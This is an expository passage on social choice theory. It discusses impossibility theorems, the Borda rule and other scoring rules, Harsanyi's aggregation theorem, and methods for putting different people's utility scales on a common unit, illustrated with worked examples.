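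The last column lists the extra conditions. Strong unanimity means that an option also ranks higher if it is better for some raters and worse for none. Continuity means that tiny changes in utilities never make the ranking jump. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which rater has which utility. Separability means that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on raters who are equally well off under both. Minimal equity excludes rules that always favor the better-off rater when two raters' interests conflict.

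| Rescaling that must leave the verdict unchanged | Rules left standing | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing rescaling, separate for each rater | Dictatorship | Unanimity |
| Separate unit and separate zero for each rater | Dictatorship | Unanimity |
| Common unit, separate zeros | Weighted sum of utilities | Unanimity, continuity |
| Common unit, separate zeros | Plain sum of utilities | Unanimity, anonymity |
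| Any increasing rescaling, the same for everyone | Leximin | Strong unanimity, anonymity, separability, minimal equity; at least three raters |
| Common unit and common zero | Plain sum of utilities | Strong unanimity, anonymity, separability, continuity; at least three raters |
| Separate units, fixed zero, all utilities positive | Product of utilities, each raised to a power | Strong unanimity, continuity |

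D’Aspremont and Gevers set out a second proof of Sen's result, which follows from the third row. If rescaling each rater's utilities separately can't change a rule's ranking, rescaling them all together can't change it either, so the rule has to follow a weighted sum whenever the two totals differ. Suppose Ana and Ben both have positive weight, say 1 each, and a change gives Ana 3 units and takes 2 from Ben. The weighted sum rises by 1. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, he loses 20 and the sum falls by 17. The rule must rank the options the same way in both cases, so at most one rater can have positive weight, and that rater is a dictator.

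Two options with equal totals show why a common unit and anonymity lead to a plain sum. Option A gives Ana 5 and Ben 1, while option B gives Ana 2 and Ben 4. By anonymity, we can swap the numbers under A, so that Ana has 1 and Ben has 5. Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 from both of Ana's utilities and 4 from both of Ben's. Option A now gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and option B gives Ana 1 and Ben 0. These are the same two numbers in a different order, so the options tie. The mathematician John Milnor used this method in 1954 to show that options with equal totals always tie. If one total is larger, unanimity puts that option ahead.

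The swap assumes that a 5 for Ana counts the same as a 5 for Ben. This is much stronger than May's anonymity, which only lets voters exchange whole ballots. But under the table's background assumptions, the weaker kind implies the stronger one. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if a rule satisfies the stronger kind and each rater's scale has its own unit and zero, all the options tie. So as long as independence holds, treating raters equally can't replace a comparison between them.

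Leximin requires only that levels of well-being be comparable between raters. It chooses the option whose worst-off rater is better off, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. If we replace separability and minimal equity with continuity, and require only ordinary unanimity, the rule must instead rank options by the level of whoever occupies some fixed position, such as the worst-off or the median rater.

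Some rules remain unavailable even when both levels and differences of utility can be compared across people. In an example from Roberts, a rule treats utilities of 8 and 14 for two people as just as good as 10 each. It must then treat 9 and 12, and also 6 and 18, the same way, because rescaling utilities around 10 turns the first pair into either of the others. No rule in this setting can give inequality more weight as it grows.

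The last row of the table gives each rater a separate unit but fixes the zero. Suppose a change doubles Ana's utility from 2 to 4 and lowers Ben's from 9 to 6. The product rises from 18 to 24, so the rule with equal powers favours the change, and multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 makes no difference. But adding 100 to both of Ana's utilities reverses the result, since 102 × 9 is more than 104 × 6. The rule therefore needs a meaningful zero. John Nash's theory of bargaining sets it at the outcome if the parties fail to agree. A ranking contains no such point, although a rater could mark which options are worse than having none of them.

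### Why knowing the spacing is not enough

Suppose each of the five raters told us exactly where their middle option lies between their best and their worst. We would then know s, which the rankings alone can't give us. But a rule that satisfies independence couldn't use s to choose between A and B, because for a majority rater s compares the gap between B and C with the gap between A and C, and both gaps involve C. If we drop independence, the rule can use s, but it still needs a value for w. So knowing every rater's spacing doesn't help us choose between A and B unless the raters' units or levels are comparable, or we drop independence and let the rule's treatment of the other options replace the missing comparison.

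Even some knowledge of w may not be enough. Suppose we knew only that each minority rater would gain more from B than each majority rater would lose. We still couldn't tell whether B has the higher total, because that requires the gain to be more than one and a half times the loss. Roberts shows that if a rule uses only the order of people's gains and losses between two options, and meets the counterparts of Arrow's conditions, it must give two people equal weight and ignore everyone else.

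Options other than the two being compared can also help us weigh gains against losses. Suppose that moving from A to B benefits Ana but harms Ben and Cal, and that Ana's gain is larger than either loss. To find out whether it is also larger than their combined loss, we could look for an option Z that Ben prefers to A by exactly as much as Cal would lose. Ben's gap between Z and B then equals the combined loss, and we can compare it with Ana's gain. Roberts concludes that the usual argument for adding utilities relies on some information about "irrelevant" alternatives, even though adding them formally satisfies independence. A complete ban on such information would therefore rule out utilitarian rules as well as Borda's.

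### Does escaping Arrow require comparisons between people?

In the 1970s several theorists summed up Arrow's and Sen's results by saying that social choice must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, finds this claim false as stated. The Borda rule uses only rankings, has no dictator and meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence. Relative utilitarianism, which adds utilities after setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, does the same for cardinal information. Most social choice theorists now say instead that we have to either compare people's welfare or give up independence.

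Baccelli argues that giving up independence is itself a way of comparing people. Giving it up helps only because the other options then provide a quantity that no permitted rescaling changes, so we can compare it across raters. For the Borda rule, this quantity is the number of options a rater places below a given one. For relative utilitarianism, it is how far up a rater's own range an option lies. Arrow had noticed this by 1967, when he wrote that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons". The product rule meets independence and lets each person have a separate unit, but it compares proportional changes, such as a doubling of Ana's utility and the loss of a third of Ben's. Baccelli concludes that any acceptable rule must compare either people's welfare or some other fact about them.

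Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond considered a similar claim in 2004 and did not find it very profound, since even choosing a dictator requires some comparison. Baccelli answers that non-dictatorship already excludes comparing people by name, so what remains is informative. The argument covers most rules that theorists have proposed, but not every possible rule, because it assumes that we can convert each rater's utilities without looking at anyone else's.

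Baccelli's conclusion does not establish that rankings reveal preference strength. In the five-rater case, the minority raters put one option between B and A, while the majority raters put none between A and B. This compares how people ranked the options, so Baccelli describes the Borda rule as comparing personal data other than welfare. Treating a larger gap in rank as a stronger preference requires a further assumption, which the ballots can't confirm.

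Lehtinen objects to judging voting rules by conditions like Arrow's, because the conditions describe what happens when everyone votes sincerely, and people often don't. Suppose a committee votes on A against B, and then on the winner against C. A member who slightly prefers A to B but dreads C may vote for B in the first round, because B has a better chance of beating C. The result of the first vote then depends on C and on how strongly members feel, even though majority rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition when everyone votes sincerely. Lehtinen argues that strategic voting leads to violations of every condition that distinguishes one common rule from another.

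In Lehtinen's 2007 and 2008 models, strategic voting made the option with the greatest total utility win more often under every common voting rule studied. Options with broad support tended to attract strategic votes, while those with passionate supporters and many opponents did not. If strategic voting is beneficial, a condition that strategic voting violates is a poor test of a voting rule. Lehtinen proposes assuming utilities for the voters and checking how often each rule picks the option with the greatest total.

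Clifford Hildreth argued in 1953 that majority rule itself involves comparing people, because it weighs the number who would gain against the number who would lose. Lehtinen replies that a voting rule only counts ballots, and that the comparison between people enters through the utilities we use to judge the outcome. As long as we test every rule with the same utilities, a change of scale gives no rule an unfair advantage.

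The test still depends on which utilities we assume. In the five-rater case with s = 1/2, a rule that picks A passes if w is 1/2 and fails if w is 1. The benefits of strategic voting also depend on voters having some idea of what others will do and caring about the result. Raters who work alone, ranking options for an outcome that will not affect them, may have little reason to vote strategically, so their ballots would not convey preference strength in this way.

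## Where does the spacing between ranks come from?

A scoring rule needs a value for the middle score s before anyone counts the ballots, and the ballots don't supply one. Scoring rules, which social choice theorists call positional rules, can use any scores that never rise from first place to last. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the winner unchanged, so we can fix first place at 1 and last place at 0. That leaves only s to choose when there are three options, and eight scores when there are ten.

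In 1781 Borda proposed making all the gaps between adjacent ranks equal. Under his rule an option earns one point for each option that a rater places below it, so its total counts its wins in head-to-head comparisons. Across the five raters, each option is in ten comparisons. B wins seven, A six and C two, double their earlier totals of 3.5, 3 and 1. Win rates also connect the Borda rule to reward models trained on wins and losses.

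### Laplace's derivation of equal spacing

Borda argued that if a rater puts A first, B second and C third, we have no reason to think that B is closer to A than to C, so we should place it halfway. Pierre-Simon Laplace later turned this into a calculation. Suppose that each option has some merit between 0 and 1 in a rater's eyes, that every value is equally likely, and that the options' merits are independent. A sensible score for first place is then the average merit of options that come first, and likewise for the other places.

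Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, give a short proof that these averages are equally spaced. Drop four points at random on a circle with a circumference of 1. They divide the circle into four arcs, and since nothing distinguishes one arc from another, each has an average length of 1/4. Now cut the circle at the first point and straighten it into a line from 0 to 1. The other three points are three random merits, and the average distance from each to the next, and from the outer two to the ends of the line, is 1/4. The average merits are therefore 3/4 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/4 for third, so

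s = (1/2 − 1/4) / (3/4 − 1/4) = 1/2

With m options, the same argument uses m + 1 points and gives gaps of 1/(m + 1).

The spacing is equal only on average. In Laplace's model, a rater's middle option is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two. Halfway is the best guess for each rater, and the errors in these guesses tend to cancel when there are many raters.

Ignorance alone doesn't justify the assumption that every merit is equally likely, though. Suppose someone ranks three square tablecloths by size, and we assume that every side length from 0 to 1 metre is equally likely. The average side lengths are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of a metre, which are equally spaced. But the average areas are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 square metres, so s is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about the tablecloths could just as well assume that every area is equally likely, which contradicts the first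 assumption. Before we can apply Laplace's argument to preferences, we have to decide which scale the merits are spread evenly along.

### Other distributions give other spacings

Suppose merits follow an exponential distribution, in which most options are mediocre and a few are very good. Light bulbs that fail at random, without wearing out, have lifetimes of this kind. If three such bulbs last a year on average, the first failure comes after 1/3 of a year on average. Two bulbs remain, so the next failure takes another 1/2 year on average, and the last bulb lasts one more year on average. The average lifetimes are therefore 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6 of a year, and the gap at the top is twice the gap at the bottom. This gives s = 1/3, the value at which A and B tie in the five-rater case.

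The table shows the same calculation for other distributions. In the Pareto distribution used here, the chance that a merit exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so very good options are more common than under the exponential distribution.

| Distribution of merits | Average merit of best, middle and worst | s | Winner among the five raters when w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 3.2, 1.6, 1.2 | 1/5 | A |
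| Exponential | 11/6, 5/6, 1/3 | 1/3 | A and B tie |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2 | B |
| From 0 to 1, with higher merits proportionally more likely | 6/7, 24/35, 16/35 | 4/7 | B |

With three options, any symmetric distribution gives s = 1/2, so a bell curve leads to the Borda rule just as the uniform distribution does. With four options, a standard bell curve no longer does, because the average merits are about 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03, which makes the top and bottom gaps larger than the middle one.

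### Scores that maximise expected utility

If we know how utilities are distributed, we can work out the best score for each place in a ranking. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, assume that each rater's utility for each option is an independent draw from one distribution, on a scale that all raters share. They prove that, among rules that use only rankings, a scoring rule maximizes expected average utility if its score for each place is the average utility of options in that place. If a rater puts an option second, our best estimate of her utility for it is the average utility of second-placed options. An option's points are the sum of these estimates across raters, so the option with the most points also has the highest expected total utility.

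Apesteguia and colleagues also show how the distribution of utilities affects the scores. If low utilities are more common than high ones, the gaps grow towards the top of the ranking, and the best rule is closer to plurality voting. If high utilities are more common, most of a rater's favourites are about equally good and the large gaps are near the bottom, so the best rule is closer to the veto rule. The scores also depend on the goal. If we want to help whoever is worst off instead of raising the average, the best rule is approximately a scoring rule that is even closer to the veto rule.

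Robert Weber found in 1978 that, for uniform utilities, the Borda rule does best among scoring rules as the number of raters grows. Apesteguia and colleagues' theorem covers any number of raters and all rules that use rankings. Boutilier and colleagues reached a similar result with a weaker assumption. They require only that each rater's set of utilities is drawn independently from a distribution that treats all the options alike, so a rater's utilities for different options can be correlated.

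These assumptions make every ranking equally likely, which Boutilier and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. They also prevent us from learning about one rater from the others. All five raters in our example place B above C, which suggests that C may be a poor option. If it is, the majority's middle option, B, is probably closer to A than to C, and s should be above 1/2. But if raters' utilities are independent, we can't use the minority's low opinion of C to estimate how much the majority dislike it.

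How we compare one rater's scale with another's affects the spacing, s, as well as the weight, even when we know the distribution of utilities. Averaging utilities in a common unit gives more influence to raters whose utilities cover a wide range, and with exponential utilities it produces s = 1/3. If we instead rescaled each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, the middle option would average about 0.39, and B would beat A.

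When nobody knows the distribution, Boutilier and colleagues suggest estimating the best scores from a sample of people who have given numerical ratings. They tried this on the eight most-rated jokes on a website where users rated jokes from −10 to 10. The scores they learned, from first place to last, were 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0. The gaps at the top and bottom were ten times as large as those in between.

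They then divided other users into 406 groups of 100 and used each group's rankings to pick a joke. On average, the joke picked by the learned scores had a total rating within 1% of that of the group's best joke. The Borda rule did slightly better than the learned scores, which had fitted some of the noise in the sample. A rule with much larger gaps at the top also came within 1%. Equal spacing therefore described these users inaccurately but did little harm. The percentages look small partly because the researchers had shifted the ratings to run from 0 to 20, which raises all the totals and brings their ratios closer to 1. The test also assumed that one user's 5 meant the same as another's, so it checked the spacing between ranks but not the weight given to each user.

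### Does adding raters help?

*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) covers the case where we know neither raters' exact utilities nor how to compare them. Each rater has a weight that converts their utilities into a common unit. We don't know the weights, but we assume that they vary independently around the same average. We also see each rater's utilities only with random errors that average zero. Under these conditions, as the number of raters grows, the option with the highest estimated total becomes almost certain to have the highest true total, as long as the best option's average lead over the others doesn't shrink towards zero.

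A ranking fits this description if we treat the score for each place as an estimate of the utility of the option in that place. The rankings can then follow any pattern and no longer need to be equally likely. But we still have to assume that each score equals the average utility at its place, and that a rater's weight is unrelated to their ranking.

Suppose our five raters become 5,000 in the same proportions, and s is 1/2. If individual weights vary widely but average 1 in both groups, the true totals will be close to 3,000 for A and 3,500 for B, and the Borda rule correctly picks B. If the minority's weights average 1/2, B's total falls to about 2,500 and A is better, but the Borda rule still picks B. Adding more raters doesn't correct this error, because it cancels out random differences in weight but not a difference between the groups' averages.

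### Young's and Maskin's axioms

The Borda rule can also be defended without reference to utility distributions. In 1974 Peyton Young proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must treat the options alike and must choose a lone rater's favourite. If it chooses an option for each of two separate groups, it must also choose that option for the groups combined. If every pair of options splits the raters evenly, it must declare a tie among all the options.

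The last condition, called cancellation, produces the equal spacing. Suppose one rater ranks A over B over C and another ranks C over B over A. They split one to one on every pair, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each earn 1 point in total and B earns s from each rater, so s must be 1/2. But B is an excellent compromise if both raters like it almost as much as their favourite, and a poor one if both find it nearly as bad as their last choice. Cancellation makes the rule treat these cases alike, which is reasonable if, as Borda supposed, we have no idea which is more likely.

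In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues instead from a weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. This version lets the group's ranking of two options depend on how many other options each rater places between them, because that number is evidence of preference strength. Suppose we know that a rater's utilities for three options are 10, 6 and 0, but not which option has which utility. If C lies between A and B, the gap between A and B must be 10. If C is last, the gap is 4, and if C is first, it is 6. The same holds for any three utilities, so the gap is larger on average when C lies in between, if we have no prior reason to distinguish the options.

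This shows that two ranks count for more than one, but not that they count for twice as much. The factor of two comes from combining Maskin's condition with others. In the Condorcet cycle, equal treatment of raters and options forces all three options to tie. Ana and Cal each place A one rank above B, while Ben places B two ranks above A, so two one-rank preferences offset one two-rank preference. Maskin's condition extends this to every other set of ballots in which a third of the raters place B two ranks above A and the rest place A one rank above B. Among our five raters, two-fifths place B two ranks above A, which is more than a third, so B wins.

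The condition also requires a one-rank gap to count the same wherever it falls in the ranking. For a scoring rule, this means that 1 − s must equal s. Maskin acknowledges that, without more information, an outsider can't tell whether the gap between A and B is larger when C is above both or below both, so the equal treatment again rests on ignorance. If we had more information, such as evidence that utilities are roughly exponential, the condition would prevent us from using it, so someone with such evidence should reject the condition.

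Maskin doesn't assume that the rule is a scoring rule, so the full proof needs more conditions. One is that if several groups produce the same strict ranking, the groups together must put the same option first. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows that this condition is necessary with three options by constructing rules that are far from Borda's but meet Maskin's independence condition, treat all raters equally and all options equally, and respond sensibly when options rise in raters' rankings. With four or more options, Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that Maskin's independence condition, equal treatment of raters and of options, and respect for unanimity are enough to leave only the Borda rule. Maskin's proof assumes infinitely many raters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's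 independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finite numbers with a condition that limits how sensitive the rule can be to small changes in preferences.

None of Maskin's conditions explicitly compares preference strength between people, but the Borda rule does, because two raters' one-rank preferences exactly cancel another rater's opposing two-rank preference. Maskin calls this comparison "an emergent property of the joint imposition of the axioms".

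### The options on the list are arbitrary

If the number of options between A and B is evidence of strength, whoever draws up the list can affect the evidence. Suppose we add A′, a slightly worse copy of A that all five raters place directly below A. The majority now rank A over A′ over B over C, and the minority rank B over C over A over A′. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the Borda totals are:

- A: (3 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 11
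- B: (3 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 9
- A′: (3 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 6
- C: (3 × 0) + (2 × 2) = 4

Adding A′ changes the winner from B to A, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and nobody ranks A′ first. The majority's preference for A over B now counts for two ranks instead of one, because A′ lies between them. Plurality voting has the opposite weakness, since similar options can split the first-place votes. Maskin's condition prevents this vote-splitting, but it allows A to gain from a copy that nobody puts first.

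Drawing the list at random from a large set of possible options, as a defender of the Borda rule could propose, would stop anyone from manipulating the count by adding copies. The number of options between A and B would then estimate the share of that set a rater places between them, but not the difference in utility. If most possible bus-stop sites are on one street, two sites on that street may be many ranks apart and almost equally convenient. The count would measure preference strength only if the possible options were spread evenly along each rater's utility scale, as in Laplace's model.

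### What holds under every spacing

Some verdicts don't depend on the spacing. To find them, count how many raters place an option first, how many place it first or second, and so on down the ranking. For the five raters, the cumulative counts are:

| Option | First | First or second | Any place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 5 |

An option's total score is (1 − s) times the number of raters who place it first, plus s times the number who place it first or second. B has higher counts than C in both columns, so B beats C whatever the value of s. A leads B in the first column but trails in the second, so which of them wins depends on s.

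The same method works for any number of options, because each option's total is the sum of its cumulative counts, each multiplied by the gap between that place's score and the next. If one option's counts are never lower than another's and are higher somewhere, it wins under all strictly decreasing scores. If its count is lower at any place, we can make it lose by putting nearly all the difference in scores between that place and the next.

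This test can settle cases in which raters disagree. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, B over A over C, and A over C over B. A's cumulative counts are 2, 3 and 3, and B's are 1, 2 and 3, so A wins under every spacing. This result still requires all three raters to have the same spacing and weight. If the second rater strongly prefers B and the others barely prefer A, B could have the higher total utility.

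When neither option leads throughout, Wade Cook and Moshe Kress's 1990 method gives each option the decreasing scores that favour it most, then rates it by its share of the winning total. If last place earns nothing, A can reach 100% when s is below 1/3, B can when s is above it, and C can never exceed 40%, so A and B tie. To break such ties, Cook and Kress require a minimum gap between successive scores and widen it as far as possible while keeping every total at or below 1. If the minimum gap is the same at every place, the widest possible gap here is 1/7, which forces the scores to be 2/7, 1/7 and 0. The tie-break therefore returns to the equal spacing of Borda scores, and B wins with a total of 1 to A's 6/7.

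## How can raters' utility scales be given a common unit?

Even if we knew every rater's spacing s, the weight w would still depend on how we compare one rater's range with another's. Economists and philosophers have proposed several common units for this comparison. Many proposals start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group meeting certain conditions must add up its members' utilities, each multiplied by a weight.

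### Measuring one rater's gaps with lotteries

Harsanyi needed cardinal utilities for each person and derived them from preferences between lotteries. Suppose a majority rater, who ranks A over B over C, can have either B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0. The probability in between at which she is indifferent is her value of s. If it is 1/2, B is halfway between C and A on her scale.

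In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this method gives consistent numbers if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms. The first two are that she can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences never form a cycle. The third is that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two lotteries doesn't change which she prefers. The fourth is that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If the axioms hold, she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Only the zero and the unit of her scale remain arbitrary.

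### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi applied the same axioms to the group. His theorem, in a common modern version, has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms.
- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group ranks it at least as high, and ranks it higher if anyone strictly prefers it.

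It follows that there are positive weights such that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Take two people, Ana and Ben, and set each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Let W(a, b) be the group's utility when Ana has utility a and Ben has utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Assume that any outcome for Ana can occur together with any outcome for Ben. Now compare two lotteries that depend on a fair coin:

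| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ana has a, Ben has b | Both have 0 |
| Second lottery | Ana has a, Ben has 0 | Ana has 0, Ben has b |

Both lotteries give Ana an even chance of a and Ben an even chance of b, so each of them is indifferent, and the group must be too. Since the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, half of W(a, b) must equal half of W(a, 0) plus half of W(0, b). Doubling both sides gives W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b), so the group's utility is the sum of one part that depends only on Ana's utility and another that depends only on Ben's.

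We can find Ana's part of the group's utility by holding Ben at his worst outcome. Ana is indifferent between having utility a for certain and a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. Nothing changes for Ben, so the group is also indifferent, and its utility satisfies W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). W(1, 0) is Ana's weight. The same argument gives Ben's weight, and the group's utility is the weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities.

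Someone who cares about equality can reject the first step. If a and b are both high, the first lottery always leaves Ana and Ben about equally well off, while the second always leaves one of them at the bottom. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the group axioms for a related reason. If only one of them can have something, and it would be equally good for either to get it, the axioms make the group indifferent between giving it to Ana and tossing a coin, although the coin seems fairer.

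### Why the theorem leaves the weights open

A person's weight means nothing until we choose a scale for their utilities, and their preferences between lotteries don't determine that scale. Suppose Ana's weight is 2 and a change raises her utility by 3, which adds 6 to the group's total. If we double all of Ana's utilities and halve her weight, the same change raises her utility by 6 and still adds 6 to the total. Her preferences and the group's ranking stay the same.

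Choosing the scales doesn't determine the weights either. Suppose s is 1/2 in the five-rater case and every rater's utilities run from 0 to 1. A group that weights everyone equally ranks B above A, while a group that gives each minority rater half the weight of a majority rater ranks A above B. Both groups can satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. His theorem proves that some set of weights describes a given group ranking, but a pooling rule has to produce that ranking.

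In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin get equal weights by adding the stronger kind of anonymity, under which Ana and Ben can exchange utility numbers. But that condition is reasonable only if their scales already share a unit.

The weights are easier to find if the group does not simply add utilities. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* considers groups that give extra priority to whoever is worst off, for instance by averaging the mean utility and the lowest utility. Such a group's choices follow different patterns depending on whether Ana or Ben is worse off, so an observer can work out when the group considers them equally well off, and from that how it compares their scales. Mononen calls plain utilitarianism a "knife-edge case" in which this is impossible. But we can use the method only to uncover a comparison the group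 has already made, not to judge whether it is right.

### Do lotteries measure preference strength?

Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that Harsanyi's utilities might not measure how well off people are, and John Weymark later formalized the argument. A person's choices between lotteries depend on her attitude to risk as well as on how much she would gain. Suppose that, for each majority rater, B is really only a quarter of the way from C to A in value. If these raters are cautious, they may still be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. The lottery method then gives s = 1/2, and B wins by 3.5 to 3 with equal weights. With the true spacing of 1/4, A wins by 3 to 2.75.

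In this example, the rater's utility is the square root of her well-being. If everyone is like her, adding utilities is not the same as adding well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has 0, their utilities add up to only about 3.2, even though total well-being is still 10. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, Harsanyi's sum then gives priority to people who are worse off, so it isn't utilitarian.

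Harsanyi replied that Sen would be maximising the same sum and merely refusing to call it welfare, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi better in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no precise meaning when people compared the sizes of gains. Similarly, someone who says one box is twice the size of another could mean its height, surface area or volume. On Greaves's view, there was no earlier exact quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong, and lotteries offer one reasonable way to make the idea precise.

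*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016) considers someone who already ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's utilities. It proves that if this person also accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries, the utilities being added must be the ones measured by people's preferences over lotteries. This answers Sen's objection for those who are already utilitarians, but it doesn't give others a reason to adopt utilitarianism.

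One person's gaps can also be measured without risk. In 1936 Franz Alt used people's rankings of exchanges. If a rater thinks swapping C for B is as good as swapping B for A, then B is halfway between C and A for that rater. But Alt's method, like the lottery method, applies to only one person at a time. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted sum.

### Does the theorem fix the comparison itself?

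John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we can get the weights from our judgments about whom it is better to help. If we judge that it is better to help Ana than Ben, we are also judging that Ana's benefit is greater. We can always choose people's scales so that every weight in Harsanyi's sum equals 1, and Broome uses those scales to compare people's benefits.

Broome's view rules out some claims that seem sensible. A doctor may treat Ben first because he is worse off, while believing that Ana would benefit more. On Broome's view, either the doctor is wrong about the sizes of the benefits, or the priority given to Ben is already part of what "greater" means. Likewise, a biased judge who counts Ana's interests ten times as much as Ben's would be judging that her benefits are ten times as great.

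In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Nebel (2022) argues that Harsanyi's theorem neither requires comparisons between people nor provides them, because the weights are constants with units of their own. A shopkeeper can add the value of three kilograms of flour at £2 per kilogram to the value of four litres of milk at £1 per litre and get £10, but the prices don't imply that a kilogram is larger than a litre. In the same way, Ana's weight can convert her units into units of overall value without determining whether her gain is larger than Ben's.

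Even if Broome is right about what "greater benefit" means, his view doesn't help with the five raters. We would first have to judge whether the minority's gain from B counts for more than the majority's loss, and we wanted a common unit so that we could make that judgment.

### The range from worst to best

One way to get a unit is to assume that everyone's range is equally large. Relative utilitarianism rescales each rater's utilities with the formula

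[u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

and adds up the results. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change was to drop the part of his independence condition that prevents a rule from responding to preference strength.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, instead add one condition to Harsanyi's. If Ana and Ben have opposite but equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference as a change in the probability of getting one's best outcome rather than one's worst. If Ana's gain and Ben's loss are both 0.3, the group is indifferent only if 0.3 times Ana's weight equals 0.3 times Ben's, so their weights must be equal.

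The result depends on treating 0.3 of Ana's range as equal in strength to 0.3 of Ben's. Karni and Weymark present this as an ethical judgement and cite Robbins's assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction. They acknowledge that this judgement treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if their capacities differ.

In an example from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021), five kindergarten children have two options. Four slightly prefer the first, which lets each of them choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and will receive treatment only under the second option. If we rescale each child's utilities over these two options, the child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the first option wins four to one.

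The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. If each majority rater values B at 0.33 and each minority rater values C at 0.5, A beats B by 3.00 to 2.99. Suppose the raters then consider another option, D. The majority raters place D as far below C as C is below A, while the minority raters consider D exactly as bad as A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater, before D | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | – |
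| Majority rater, after D | 1 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minority rater, before and after | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total before D | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Total after D | 3.00 | 3.995 | 2.50 | 0 |

Adding D makes B the winner by nearly a full point, although nobody feels differently about A, B or C. D doubles the majority's range, so their preference for A over B counts half as much as before.

We could avoid this by setting each rater's scale once, over all the options they might ever face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, favours this approach and proves that any method of the kind it studies can produce cycles if it rescales separately for each decision. The Condorcet cycle is an example. With only two options, rescaling gives every rater the same gap between them, so the result is a majority vote, and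 Ana, Ben and Cal would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A single scale also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. If Ana's range covers everything from a long illness to a happy retirement, the difference between two bus stop sites may take up only a tiny part of it. But we would need to know where each option falls among everything that could happen to each rater, and we usually know far less than that.

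### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mainly discuss comparisons between moral theories, for someone unsure which is true, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. They object that range scaling ignores everything between the best and worst options. Suppose there are 100 possible sites for a bus stop. Ana thinks half are perfect and half are useless. Ben thinks one is perfect, one is useless, and the other 98 are equally good and halfway between. With range scaling, a choice between two sites matters either a great deal to Ana or not at all, while Ben is nearly always indifferent.

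They propose giving everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread around their average. The formula is

[u(x) − average utility] / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is 0.5 for Ana and about 0.07 for Ben, so Ben's differences count for about seven times as much as they would with range scaling. This gives him more influence over the decisions he cares about. But if the useless sites really are equally bad for both of them, it also exaggerates his preferences sevenfold.

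Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance with the principle of equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the result, so we can measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If we treat the utilities as coordinates and use straight-line distance, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. But by the same argument, measuring distance by the largest single difference leads to range scaling, and adding up the absolute differences leads to a third method. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

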